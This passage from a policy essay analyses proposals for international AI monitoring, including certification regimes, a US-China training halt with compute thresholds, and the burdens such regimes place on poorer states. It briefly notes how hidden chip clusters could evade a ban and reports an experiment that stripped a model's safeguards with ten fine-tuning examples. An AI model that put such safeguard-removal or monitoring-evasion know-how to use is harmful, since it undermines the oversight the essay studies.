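Trager and colleagues base their design partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines but does not impose penalties. The US regulator can then ban a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short, so any government whose airlines want to land in the United States has a reason to supervise them.

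A new International AI Organization would audit governments in the same way. It might require governments to license training runs above 10^24 operations, the companies that carry them out, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. National regulators would deal with the companies, so foreign inspectors would see fewer commercial secrets than under a system like the IAEA's.

Certified countries would refuse imports that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Trager and colleagues suggest making these trade restrictions a condition of certification. In the ten-state example, three members defeated the penalty by quietly trading with a state that had left. Under this rule, they would risk exclusion themselves. Governments usually have to make a political effort to punish an outsider, but here they would have to make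 one to avoid punishing it.

The rule makes the regime stronger while every important state belongs to it, but more fragile if a large economy leaves. The ten-state regime has a tipping point at eight members, so if one state left and two close trading partners followed, each of the other seven would do better by leaving too. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of a key state could set off such a cascade.

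They recommend starting with a smaller group if necessary, partly because its existence could encourage others to negotiate. Such a group might persuade a country that sells AI products to its members, but it would be less likely to persuade the country that makes the best models, because members would have to give up those models to punish it.

Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a company had used uncertified AI to design a car or write its software. The proposal works best for chips and for AI services sold openly. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods.

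Trager and his co-authors leave out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. They expect serious risks to appear first in the private sector, where they also think agreement should be easier. But a government could accept civilian certification and continue the same work in a military laboratory. A year later, Trager and two different co-authors concluded that civilian rules could not be the foundation of a regime for military AI.

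### A halt led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They want no one to build superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think that research could take decades.

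The proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models.

If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A hidden group of chips that size could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would be very slow to carry out a banned one.

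That protection would weaken as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10^22 operations to achieve what now takes 10^24, and the 18-day run would be as dangerous as the five-year one is today. The treaty would therefore also ban some AI research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for that research, so interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help enforce the ban.

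Neither government has agreed to anything like this. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will did not exist in 2025, but expect that leaders who understood the risk would act. They propose building up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The stages are a better answer to the lack of political will than the prediction about leaders, because some leaders may understand the argument and still think the danger is small or the lead in AI is worth keeping. Early stages would at least give both countries some practice in checking each other.

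Other countries might also catch up while the United States and China paused. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without restraining anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore propose offering outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and threatening those that refuse with export controls, then sanctions, and finally measures to disrupt their work. A joint American and Chinese threat would be much stronger than either country's alone. But sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the bombing of Iran's enrichment plants ended inspectors' access to the uranium.

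The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would leave most chips in place and rely on rapid enforcement. A member that withdrew openly could resume training quickly, so other governments might have only months to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a member by a decade or more, but it would also give up the benefits of existing AI and make the treaty less acceptable.

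Critics could also fear that a system for tracking every large group of chips and questioning researchers about their work would be useful to a repressive government. Scher and colleagues reply that whoever built an obedient superintelligence would gain far more power, which might be held by only one to ten people. They would limit the monitors by keeping their legal powers narrow, requiring transparency and having several countries share control. The comparison is convincing if superintelligence is close, but someone who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting the surveillance for much less benefit.

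### Non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation the only one of their three options with a strong precedent among powerful military technologies. As under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few states would keep the technology, agree on how to use it and compensate others for going without. The leading powers would give up little and would not have to admit inspectors. They would also have less to fear from cheating, because a tenth nuclear state changes the balance of power less than the first did.

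But non-proliferation does not stop those who already have the technology from racing each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that such racing mattered less with nuclear weapons, because a country that could already retaliate after any attack gained little from more warheads. AI might follow the same pattern if developers learned to make very capable systems safe and saw little advantage in riskier ones. If taking more risks continued to bring an advantage, having fewer competitors would only delay an accident. A non-proliferation regime would also be hard to maintain if ordinary businesses needed the same chips as dangerous projects, or if someone copied a finished model.

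Verified limits would also restrain the leaders in AI, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case of major powers accepting such limits on a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The superpowers could give up biological weapons because they had nuclear ones. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which few people considered militarily useful. The United States accepted limits on missile defences in a 1972 treaty, then withdrew once the technology began to look practical.

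The Washington naval treaty is a possible exception, since battleships were then the main measure of naval strength, though its members could still turn to cruisers and submarines. Without a clear precedent, advocates of limits on AI cannot cite past arms treaties as proof that the leading powers would agree. Such limits may still be possible, especially if governments come to fear their own systems as well as their rivals'.

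Limits might even make a late race more dangerous. Holding everyone at the same threshold would keep more competitors close together, and each would have reason to cheat if it expected another to. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that threats to retaliate later may not deter cheating if the first violator gains a decisive advantage. A treaty would need to give others enough time to intervene after cheating is detected and before the violator gains that advantage.

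An international monopoly would avoid some of these problems. The failed American plan of 1946 would have given an international authority the uranium mines and the dangerous plants. An AI version would give an international body control of advanced chips. Inspectors would not have to tell permitted training from forbidden training in national data centres, because no state would have enough chips for either.

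The strongest objection is that whoever controlled the monopoly could dominate everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest requiring cryptographic keys from several countries before a training run could start, and building the data centres where any major power could attack them. Either measure might stop an unwanted training run, but it would not recover a model that somebody had already copied. A power that held a copy might also have an incentive to destroy the data centres so that nobody else could match it.

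A group of allies might create a monopoly without every state's consent. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that if the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, the two might get so far ahead that no other power could catch up. China would probably see that as an attempt at domination and race harder, at least until its position became hopeless. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too early to say which of the three options is most feasible.

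### A coalition of middle powers

Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers ban the development of superintelligence among themselves and use joint trade restrictions to press the superpowers to do the same. Such states have some leverage because the Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korea makes much of the world's advanced memory, and Japan supplies materials and equipment that chip factories need.

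The United States could refuse to join and could retaliate. Many of these countries depend on it for defence, and the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their chip controls in 2023 under American pressure. Supporters can answer that Washington would find it harder to punish many allies at once than one. That is true only if the allies stay together, and each would have reason to accept a separate deal. Refusing to sell chipmaking equipment would also work slowly, since data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

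A more modest coalition could prepare for an agreement instead of trying to impose one. Its members could open their data centres to each other's inspectors, find out what goes wrong and offer the tested inspection system to the United States and China. This would replace some of the guesswork about inspections with experience, though it would not restrain the leading developers.

### What AI developers have asked for

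Statements of support are weaker evidence of willingness to accept monitoring than actions are, because a government or company can endorse monitoring long before anyone asks to enter its buildings. These statements still show what people are prepared to defend in public, and their details show how far people have committed themselves.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to slow automated AI development if that became necessary.

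The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They are experts in the technology, and some have an interest in avoiding rules that slow their own company more than its rivals. Many people signed, but the number does not show what share of employees agree, because signing was voluntary.

*Pacing the Frontier* calls for the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown. It sets no deadline or limit on training, and it doesn't mention verification or inspectors, although tools for pacing a whole industry would be little use without some way to check compliance. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote in a personal comment that companies should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved.

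Some signatories and their companies have since taken small steps in that direction, such as Jakub Pachocki's proposal for common limits and Anthropic's plan to let outside evaluators check its figures. Letting a competitor or a foreign government check them would be much stronger evidence of willingness.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

After Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents (Associated Press, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). They also planned talks on AI for November, which the White House called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

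The channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an AI agent in one country attacked a power grid in the other, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. But each side would decide what to tell the other. The announced terms set no limit on AI development and included no declarations or inspections, so the channel does not provide verification.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The news aggregator BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but larger news agencies described something narrower. The Chinese state agency Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control.

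The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described a rule that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He mentioned other safeguards but no way of checking them. More than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

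The understanding extends a promise that Presidents Biden and Xi made in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The understanding would be very hard to verify, because an observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer spent an hour considering the decision or two seconds approving a computer's recommendation. Records might show the difference, but they would also reveal how each country's forces make decisions in war.

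The US government acted more competitively that week. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead. He argued that the military promise was compatible with this competition, and it may be, but a limit on developing AI would not be.

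At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quoted him as saying, "we oppose any form of robust regulation". A treaty that limited AI training and admitted inspectors would count as robust regulation.

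American policy is less uniform than that remark suggests. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments held talks on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump's public opposition to regulation therefore does not rule out a narrow bilateral deal. China's calls for cooperation are weak evidence that it would accept intrusive checks, because Xi can support human control of AI without giving anyone access to a Chinese data centre.

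### Talks at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments and other participants use the dialogue to exchange experience and discuss cooperation, and the chairs summarise the results. The resolution covers only non-military AI and gives neither body the power to inspect a company or judge whether a state has broken a rule.

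The panel could still help a future regime by establishing which dangers scientists agree on. But the United States opposed even this modest arrangement. In February 2026, the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set out the US position at a Security Council debate in September 2025: "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". At the same meeting, Secretary-General António Guterres again called for a binding ban on weapons that select and kill people without human control. Security Council debates do not commit states to verification, and the United States, Russia and China can each veto any resolution that would establish it.

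Broad support at the UN is therefore a poor measure of support for monitoring. Most of the governments that voted for the panel have no advanced AI companies to open to scrutiny, and the panel requires very little of them. Under a monitoring regime, the few governments whose consent matters most would have to admit inspectors to their data centres.

### What opinion polls measure

The American public supports AI rules more than American policy does. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Gallup, 2025) reports a survey of about 3,100 American adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. The question included data security, so some respondents may have been thinking of their personal data rather than dangerous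 models.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for restrictions on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in September and October 2025. Sixty-four per cent said that developers should not create superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never create it. That view is closer to the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, but respondents could hold it without accepting a treaty with China, a ban on some research or higher prices for computing.

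*Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters expected international laws to play a part. However, such laws could range from shared labelling standards to surprise inspections, and people may favour them because they expect them to bind someone else.

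All three surveys predate the large advances and the summits of 2026, so current opinion may differ. None of them asked about the trade-off that a monitoring regime would create. A better question would be whether Americans would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres if American inspectors could enter Chinese ones, with the reverse put to people in China. Voters might be as reluctant as American officials were in the talks on the 1987 missile treaty, once they realised inspections would go both ways.

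## The objection that disadvantaged states bear unequal burdens

Critics object that a global monitoring regime would protect the head start of whoever developed the dangerous technology first and put the burden on everyone else. Inspections of American and Chinese data centres could be mutual, but most countries have no large AI data centre to open and few inspectors to send, and the regime would bind them too. A poor country that makes neither chips nor reactor fuel and has never threatened anyone would have to promise never to build a weapon that a few powerful states keep. Its officials would have to write reports about industries it hardly has. Foreign suppliers would refuse to sell its companies equipment that somebody might misuse, and foreign banks would leave if its controls looked weak. It would have had little say over these rules, and the states that wrote them could exempt a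 friendly state, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India in 2008.

This objection combines complaints about unequal rights, lost development, compliance costs and exclusion from rule-making. Each involves different evidence and different remedies. Money can cover the cost of an inspection, for example, but it does not address a government's resentment at having fewer rights than other states.

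### Unequal rights

The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons that every other member renounces. During the negotiations in the 1960s, India argued that the five should stop building weapons at the same time as everyone else gave up the option. The five refused, and India never joined. After India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, asked in his essay "Against Nuclear Apartheid" why deterrence should be acceptable for the five and their allies but not for India.

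The slow pace of disarmament supports the complaint. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and still had about 12,000 in 2025, most of them American or Russian. None of the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty has given up its arsenal in the 56 years since the treaty took effect, and China is enlarging its own. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

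Many states have also made the more modest request for a firm assurance that nobody will use nuclear weapons against a state that has none. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that tracks UN votes, records that the General Assembly backed the idea in 2025 by 120 votes to none. Sixty states abstained, so even this request did not get general support.

Singh was right that the nuclear rules were inconsistent, but it doesn't follow that more states should have nuclear weapons. Pakistan tested its own within weeks of India's 1998 tests, and neither country's neighbours became safer. India's objection to special privileges also lost some force in 2008, when India accepted an exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules.

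The complaint is stronger when it comes from states that kept their commitments. South Africa dismantled six nuclear bombs and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Four years later it helped persuade other members to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for new promises on disarmament. One was a complete ban on nuclear tests. Negotiators finished the text in 1996, but the ban has still not taken effect. Having agreed to make the Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent, the states without nuclear weapons could no longer threaten to let it lapse.

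### Lost development

Developing countries have long complained that supplier groups restrict peaceful trade under rules that buyers did not write. In 1991, India agreed to buy Soviet rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology for making them, so that it could launch heavier satellites. The United States said the sale broke the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a supplier group, and imposed sanctions on the Indian and Russian space agencies. In 1993, Russia agreed to sell the engines but keep the technology. India did not successfully fly its own engine of this type until January 2014.

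The delay probably did little for security, because a missile that needs liquid hydrogen loaded shortly before launch is a poor weapon, and India already had better ones. India's large space programme could eventually do without foreign help, but a poorer country might abandon the project, and nobody would record the loss.

Refused licences are a poor measure of that loss because some companies expect a refusal or a long wait and never apply. EU governments refuse several hundred dual-use exports a year out of tens of thousands of applications, so the effect looks small when only refusals are counted.

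China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly, which passed *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021) by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) listed 27 co-sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba, Ethiopia and Vanuatu. The United States and most of its allies voted against the resolution, which they saw as an attack on export controls. The ministry's *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution “Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses”* (2024) describes the aim as advancing non-proliferation and peaceful uses together.

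The UN General Assembly passed the resolution again in December 2022 and 2024, and for a fourth time in December 2026. After the latest vote, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun linked the resolution to AI and to the widening technology gap between rich and poor countries, according to Xinhua. He condemned the abuse of export controls and said a large majority had voted for the resolution, but gave no figures.

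The 2021 vote shows that the grievance is common, but not that all poorer states share China's view of it. The 78 states that supported the text make up about 40 per cent of the UN's members, and they were outnumbered by those that opposed it or abstained. The sponsors also had mixed motives. China, Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan all belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and China announced sweeping controls on rare earths in 2025.

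### The cost of complying

Membership fees are a minor problem. The poorest members of the Chemical Weapons Convention pay 0.001 per cent of the inspectorate's budget of roughly €80 million, or about €800 a year. Staffing is a greater burden. If a regime needs five trained people to run a licensing office and write declarations, that is a tenth of the supply for a government with 50 such people, compared with a thousandth for one with 5,000. The smaller government may have to take them from other work, perhaps testing drinking water.

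The largest measured costs come from penalties. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts countries with weak controls on illicit finance on its grey list. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, estimates that listing reduced the foreign capital flowing into developing and emerging economies by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. For a country with a GDP of $40 billion, that is about $3 billion a year.

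*Do Warnings Change Behavior*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, found a smaller effect. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. In the same country, that would be $130 million to $260 million a quarter, or between $0.5 billion and $1 billion if the fall lasted a year. Part of the study compares flows just before and just after FATF announces its decision, which helps separate the effect of the listing from the country's other troubles but leaves out any investors who expected the listing and left early.

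Neither estimate directly measures lost income, because some of the missing money was loans the country would have had to repay, and some may have been the criminal money FATF wants to keep out. Even so, the smaller estimate is large for a poor country, and much of the loss falls on people who had nothing to do with the failings.

Rich countries sometimes avoid the list despite serious failings. In 2016 FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but the country's other ratings were high enough to keep it off the list. A test based mainly on the number of failings can be harder on a small country with many minor ones than on a large country with one that helps criminals worldwide. In October 2024 FATF changed its criteria to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors. It also gave the least developed countries two years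 instead of one to improve before a possible listing.

### Penalties for honest reporting

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told the World Health Organization about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron. The next day, Britain announced restrictions on travel from six southern African countries. The United States soon barred most travellers from eight, some of which had reported no cases. South Africa's government said that this amounted to punishing it for its skill in sequencing genomes. Its scientists also warned that cancelled flights threatened their supplies of sequencing chemicals.

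Governments knew little about Omicron in the first few days, and a short ban might have given them time to learn more. But a Dutch laboratory then found the variant in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report. The United States kept its ban on the African countries until the end of December and imposed no similar ban on the Netherlands or Britain, where Omicron was also spreading. The ban burdened the region that had found the variant, and by then it did little to contain Omicron.

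The bans also gave other governments a reason to hide outbreaks. Suppose a government expects to lose 10 from travel bans if it reports an outbreak, and 30 if it hides the outbreak and others discover it. Hiding is the better choice if the chance of discovery is below one in three. If other countries compensated it for 6 of the 10, hiding would be better only if the chance was below about one in eight. South Africa reported anyway, but nobody can know how many governments did not. A regime that relies on declarations has the same problem with laboratory accidents or dangerous behaviour by an AI model, because the first government to report one may be the only one to suffer for it.

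### Indonesia's virus samples

Since the 1950s, countries had sent influenza samples to laboratories working with the WHO, which passed suitable viruses to vaccine companies. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more people there than in any other country. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine without Indonesia's consent. Rich countries had already reserved much of the vaccine that could be produced in a pandemic, so Indonesia was supplying viruses for a vaccine it might not be able to buy.

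Withholding the samples endangered everyone, including Indonesians, because scientists needed them to see whether the virus was becoming better at infecting people. It also led WHO members to adopt the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011, after four years of negotiations. Companies that use the WHO's influenza network now pay half its running costs, and manufacturers that want access to the viruses sign contracts promising benefits in return. Large vaccine makers typically promise to donate or reserve about a tenth of their production during a pandemic.

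No influenza pandemic has tested those promises. They bind companies, but the government of the country where the vaccines are made may want the doses first. India restricted exports of COVID-19 vaccines in 2021 when its own cases surged, and poorer countries that were counting on them had to wait.

The framework covers only influenza viruses with pandemic potential. In May 2025, WHO members adopted a broader Pandemic Agreement, under which participating manufacturers would offer the WHO 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they make during a pandemic, with at least half of that share free. Members left the terms to an annex, due for consideration in May 2026, and postponed signing the agreement until they adopted the annex. Many African governments wanted standard contracts and a record of everyone who uses a pathogen's genetic sequence. European governments worried more about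 slowing research and discouraging companies from taking part. The annex matters because a scientist who has the sequence may not need the sample, so a country that shares its data freely loses the leverage Indonesia had.

The UN General Assembly passed a separate declaration on pandemics in October 2026 by 153 votes to 3, with the United States, Israel and Argentina voting against (allAfrica, 2026). The declaration is not binding, so it does not settle who gets vaccines.

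### Unequal access to AI

Computing power for AI is even more concentrated than vaccine production. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. It also cites a study that found only 30 countries where customers could rent AI chips from a public cloud provider's local data centres. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) cites a UN agency's finding that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. More than 150 countries have no such data centres.

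A country can use AI without owning the chips that run it. Gomes reports that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the system behind the original ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Cheap access may be enough for a ministry that wants to translate schoolbooks, but the ministry would still depend on a foreign company that could raise prices, read the ministry's data or obey an order to cut off its access. The ministry would also struggle to train a model for a language that the company ignores.

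Applying the same limit to every country could make the gap in computing power permanent. Under the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, nobody could carry out the largest training runs, but existing data centres could keep running under inspection. A country without a data centre would have the same legal rights as the United States but far less computing power with which to use them.

Poorer states have begun to raise this objection. Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026) reports that 128 delegations raised AI in the UN's annual debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022. In November, a UN committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union objected. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Cuba wanted developing countries to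 help create AI and set its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the UN's next dialogue on AI.

Zambia's complaint is easier to check. According to Camelli and de Mooij, the UN gave no new money from its regular budget to the dialogue, so the dialogue depends on voluntary contributions. They also count 118 countries that belong to none of the existing international AI governance initiatives. To widen access, they propose regional centres, shared computing, data in more languages and a voluntary trust fund.

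### When an unequal burden is justified

Supporters of monitoring often reply that poorer states have the most to lose from a disaster, which the record of COVID-19 supports only in part. The WHO estimated that the pandemic caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Lower-middle-income countries had 53 per cent of these deaths and a little over 40 per cent of the world's people. Low-income countries had 4 per cent of the deaths and about 9 per cent of the people, probably because their populations are young, although many of these countries also count deaths poorly. Fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose by the end of 2021, so these countries would have been badly exposed to a disease that killed the young.

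A poor state may gain a great deal from monitoring that prevents a disaster, but that gain does not by itself answer the objection. Suppose a disaster would do the state 100 units of harm. A rule that imposes a burden of 60 units still leaves the state better off, even if an equally safe rule would have imposed only 5. Whoever chose the more burdensome rule would still owe the state an explanation.

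A better reply is that a regime can assign duties according to dangerous capability. In the 1990s the IAEA spent a large part of its inspection effort on Japan, Germany and Canada because they had large nuclear industries under safeguards. If a regime divided 1,000 days of AI inspections in proportion to computing power, the United States would receive about 750 and China 150, leaving 100 for everyone else. This burden is very unequal, but it seems fair because the states with the most dangerous capability receive the most inspections.

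By the same reasoning, the Omicron bans were unjustified once the variant was spreading in countries that faced no ban, and it is unjustified to make a state without laboratories write the same long report as a state with hundreds. The nuclear case is harder. Refusing a sixth state the bomb is justified if every new arsenal makes war more likely, but that argument also counts against the five existing arsenals. Their owners can defend the inequality as a temporary step towards disarmament, but that defence gets weaker with each decade they don't disarm.

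### Testing the remedies

Duties that grow with a state's capability address administrative burdens better than other burdens. A state with no large data centre could appoint one contact person and do little else until it bought, say, 1,000 advanced chips. The exporter would report the sale, so inspectors would not have to rely on the buyer to disclose it. This reporting matters because a permanent exemption would attract anyone trying to avoid monitoring.

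Later deadlines help a government that needs time to write laws and train staff, provided the ban itself applies from the start. The extra year that FATF gives the least developed countries is a sensible model because it postpones a penalty without permitting money laundering.

Wealthy members could also pay for poorer states' compliance, as they did through the ozone treaty's fund. Alternatively, industry could pay, as it does under the influenza framework. Nvidia's data-centre business had sales of about $115 billion in the year to January 2025, so a levy of 0.1 per cent would have raised about $115 million, roughly two-thirds of the IAEA's regular budget for safeguards. Revenue from the levy would also grow with the number of chips inspectors had to track.

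Paying governments for honest reports is harder to get right. The World Bank set up a pandemic insurance scheme in 2017, but its main payments began only after a disease had killed enough people and crossed a border. During COVID-19, 64 poor countries received about $196 million in total, but not until spring 2020. A scheme meant to encourage early warning would have to pay when a government reports something suspicious, before anybody knows how serious it is. Some reports would then be false alarms, so the payment should cover the losses from reporting and not much more.

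Giving disadvantaged states a vote addresses their complaint that they have too little say, but the voting rule determines how much influence they gain. If every decision needs unanimity, a small state can formally block one, but a superpower can pressure it to give way, as the United States pressured the states that resisted India's exemption from nuclear trade rules. If a simple majority decides, states with no AI industry could outvote the few that have one, and those few might leave. The ozone treaty's fund has a committee with seven richer and seven poorer members, so neither group can decide alone. A similar committee could work for AI inspections if it set budgets and general rules but left individual investigations to the inspectors, so that members could not trade votes to protect an ally.

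Even a fair voting rule would do little to help a government that could not afford to send anyone who understood the subject. Paying for a few technical advisers would be one of the cheapest remedies and would directly address Zambia's complaint.

### When sharing spreads the danger

Guaranteeing states access to a technology's benefits addresses their complaint about lost development, but some benefits can also help them put the technology to dangerous use. Brown and Kaplow found that states that received technical aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, though the aid may not have been the cause. A regime can reduce the risk by sharing a product instead of the means of making it.

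Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which it can sell to a member whose supply of reactor fuel fails for political reasons. Access to this reserve gives a country less need for its own enrichment plant. However, the reserve holds only enough for about one large reactor's core, and some developing countries feared that richer states would use it as an excuse to deny them enrichment altogether.

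Sometimes a safer version of the technology exists. Factories that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. A factory for mRNA vaccines, like those the WHO began to support from a centre in Cape Town in 2021, does not need to grow the dangerous microbe. Its equipment and skills are not harmless, but they let a country make its own vaccines with less risk to others.

Publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone download, run and change it, is the closest equivalent in AI to sharing the means of production. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open weights are one of the main ways for countries without advanced chips to develop their own AI. He thinks restrictions would push users towards smuggled chips, foreign cloud services and models that nobody supervises. His best evidence is an American case against a network that smuggled at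 least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The case shows that determined buyers evade controls, but not that poorer governments would do so if they had a decent legal alternative.

Gomes also admits that open weights spread risk along with independence. In one experiment he cites, researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents. He points out that this worked on a closed model too, because its owner let customers adjust it. But the owner of a closed model can watch for such attempts and cut off the customer. Nobody can recall published weights, and a country that wanted them for its hospitals has no control over who else downloads them.

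Openness therefore makes most sense for models that would do little harm even if badly misused, which probably include most of the models a school or clinic needs. For the few models that could help someone make a weapon, a regime could guarantee access through monitored data centres, including some in Africa and South America. To address the worry about dependence, the contract would have to prevent the host country or supplier from cutting off members that follow the rules. Gomes would go further and build monitoring into the chips, so that people could share model weights more freely. That would be better for poorer states if it worked, but the hardware is years away and older chips would lack it.

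### Fairness and stability

Fairness does not determine whether a regime lasts. In the ten-state example, the state that depended heavily on trade stayed in even though it would have been better off if the regime had never existed. A fair regime can collapse because a powerful state may leave an agreement that treats it well if it expects to gain more alone.

Unfairness threatens stability mainly when the aggrieved state has something that others need. Indonesia had virus samples and won a new framework, and India had a large market and strategic value and won an exemption. Chad co-sponsored China's resolution in 2021 but has no comparable leverage over AI or nuclear trade. Negotiators who cared only about keeping the regime together would compensate Indonesia and India and ignore Chad. That would also show other states that withholding cooperation wins concessions.

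The moral demand, by contrast, doesn't depend on a state's leverage. If a rule burdens Chad more than the danger requires, the other members owe it a lighter rule or compensation, even if they could safely refuse. Meeting that demand would often be inexpensive, since the states with the least leverage also tend to have the fewest dangerous facilities to monitor. It might also make the regime more durable, because a state with no leverage today may later gain some by discovering a new virus or hosting a company that wants to avoid inspectors.
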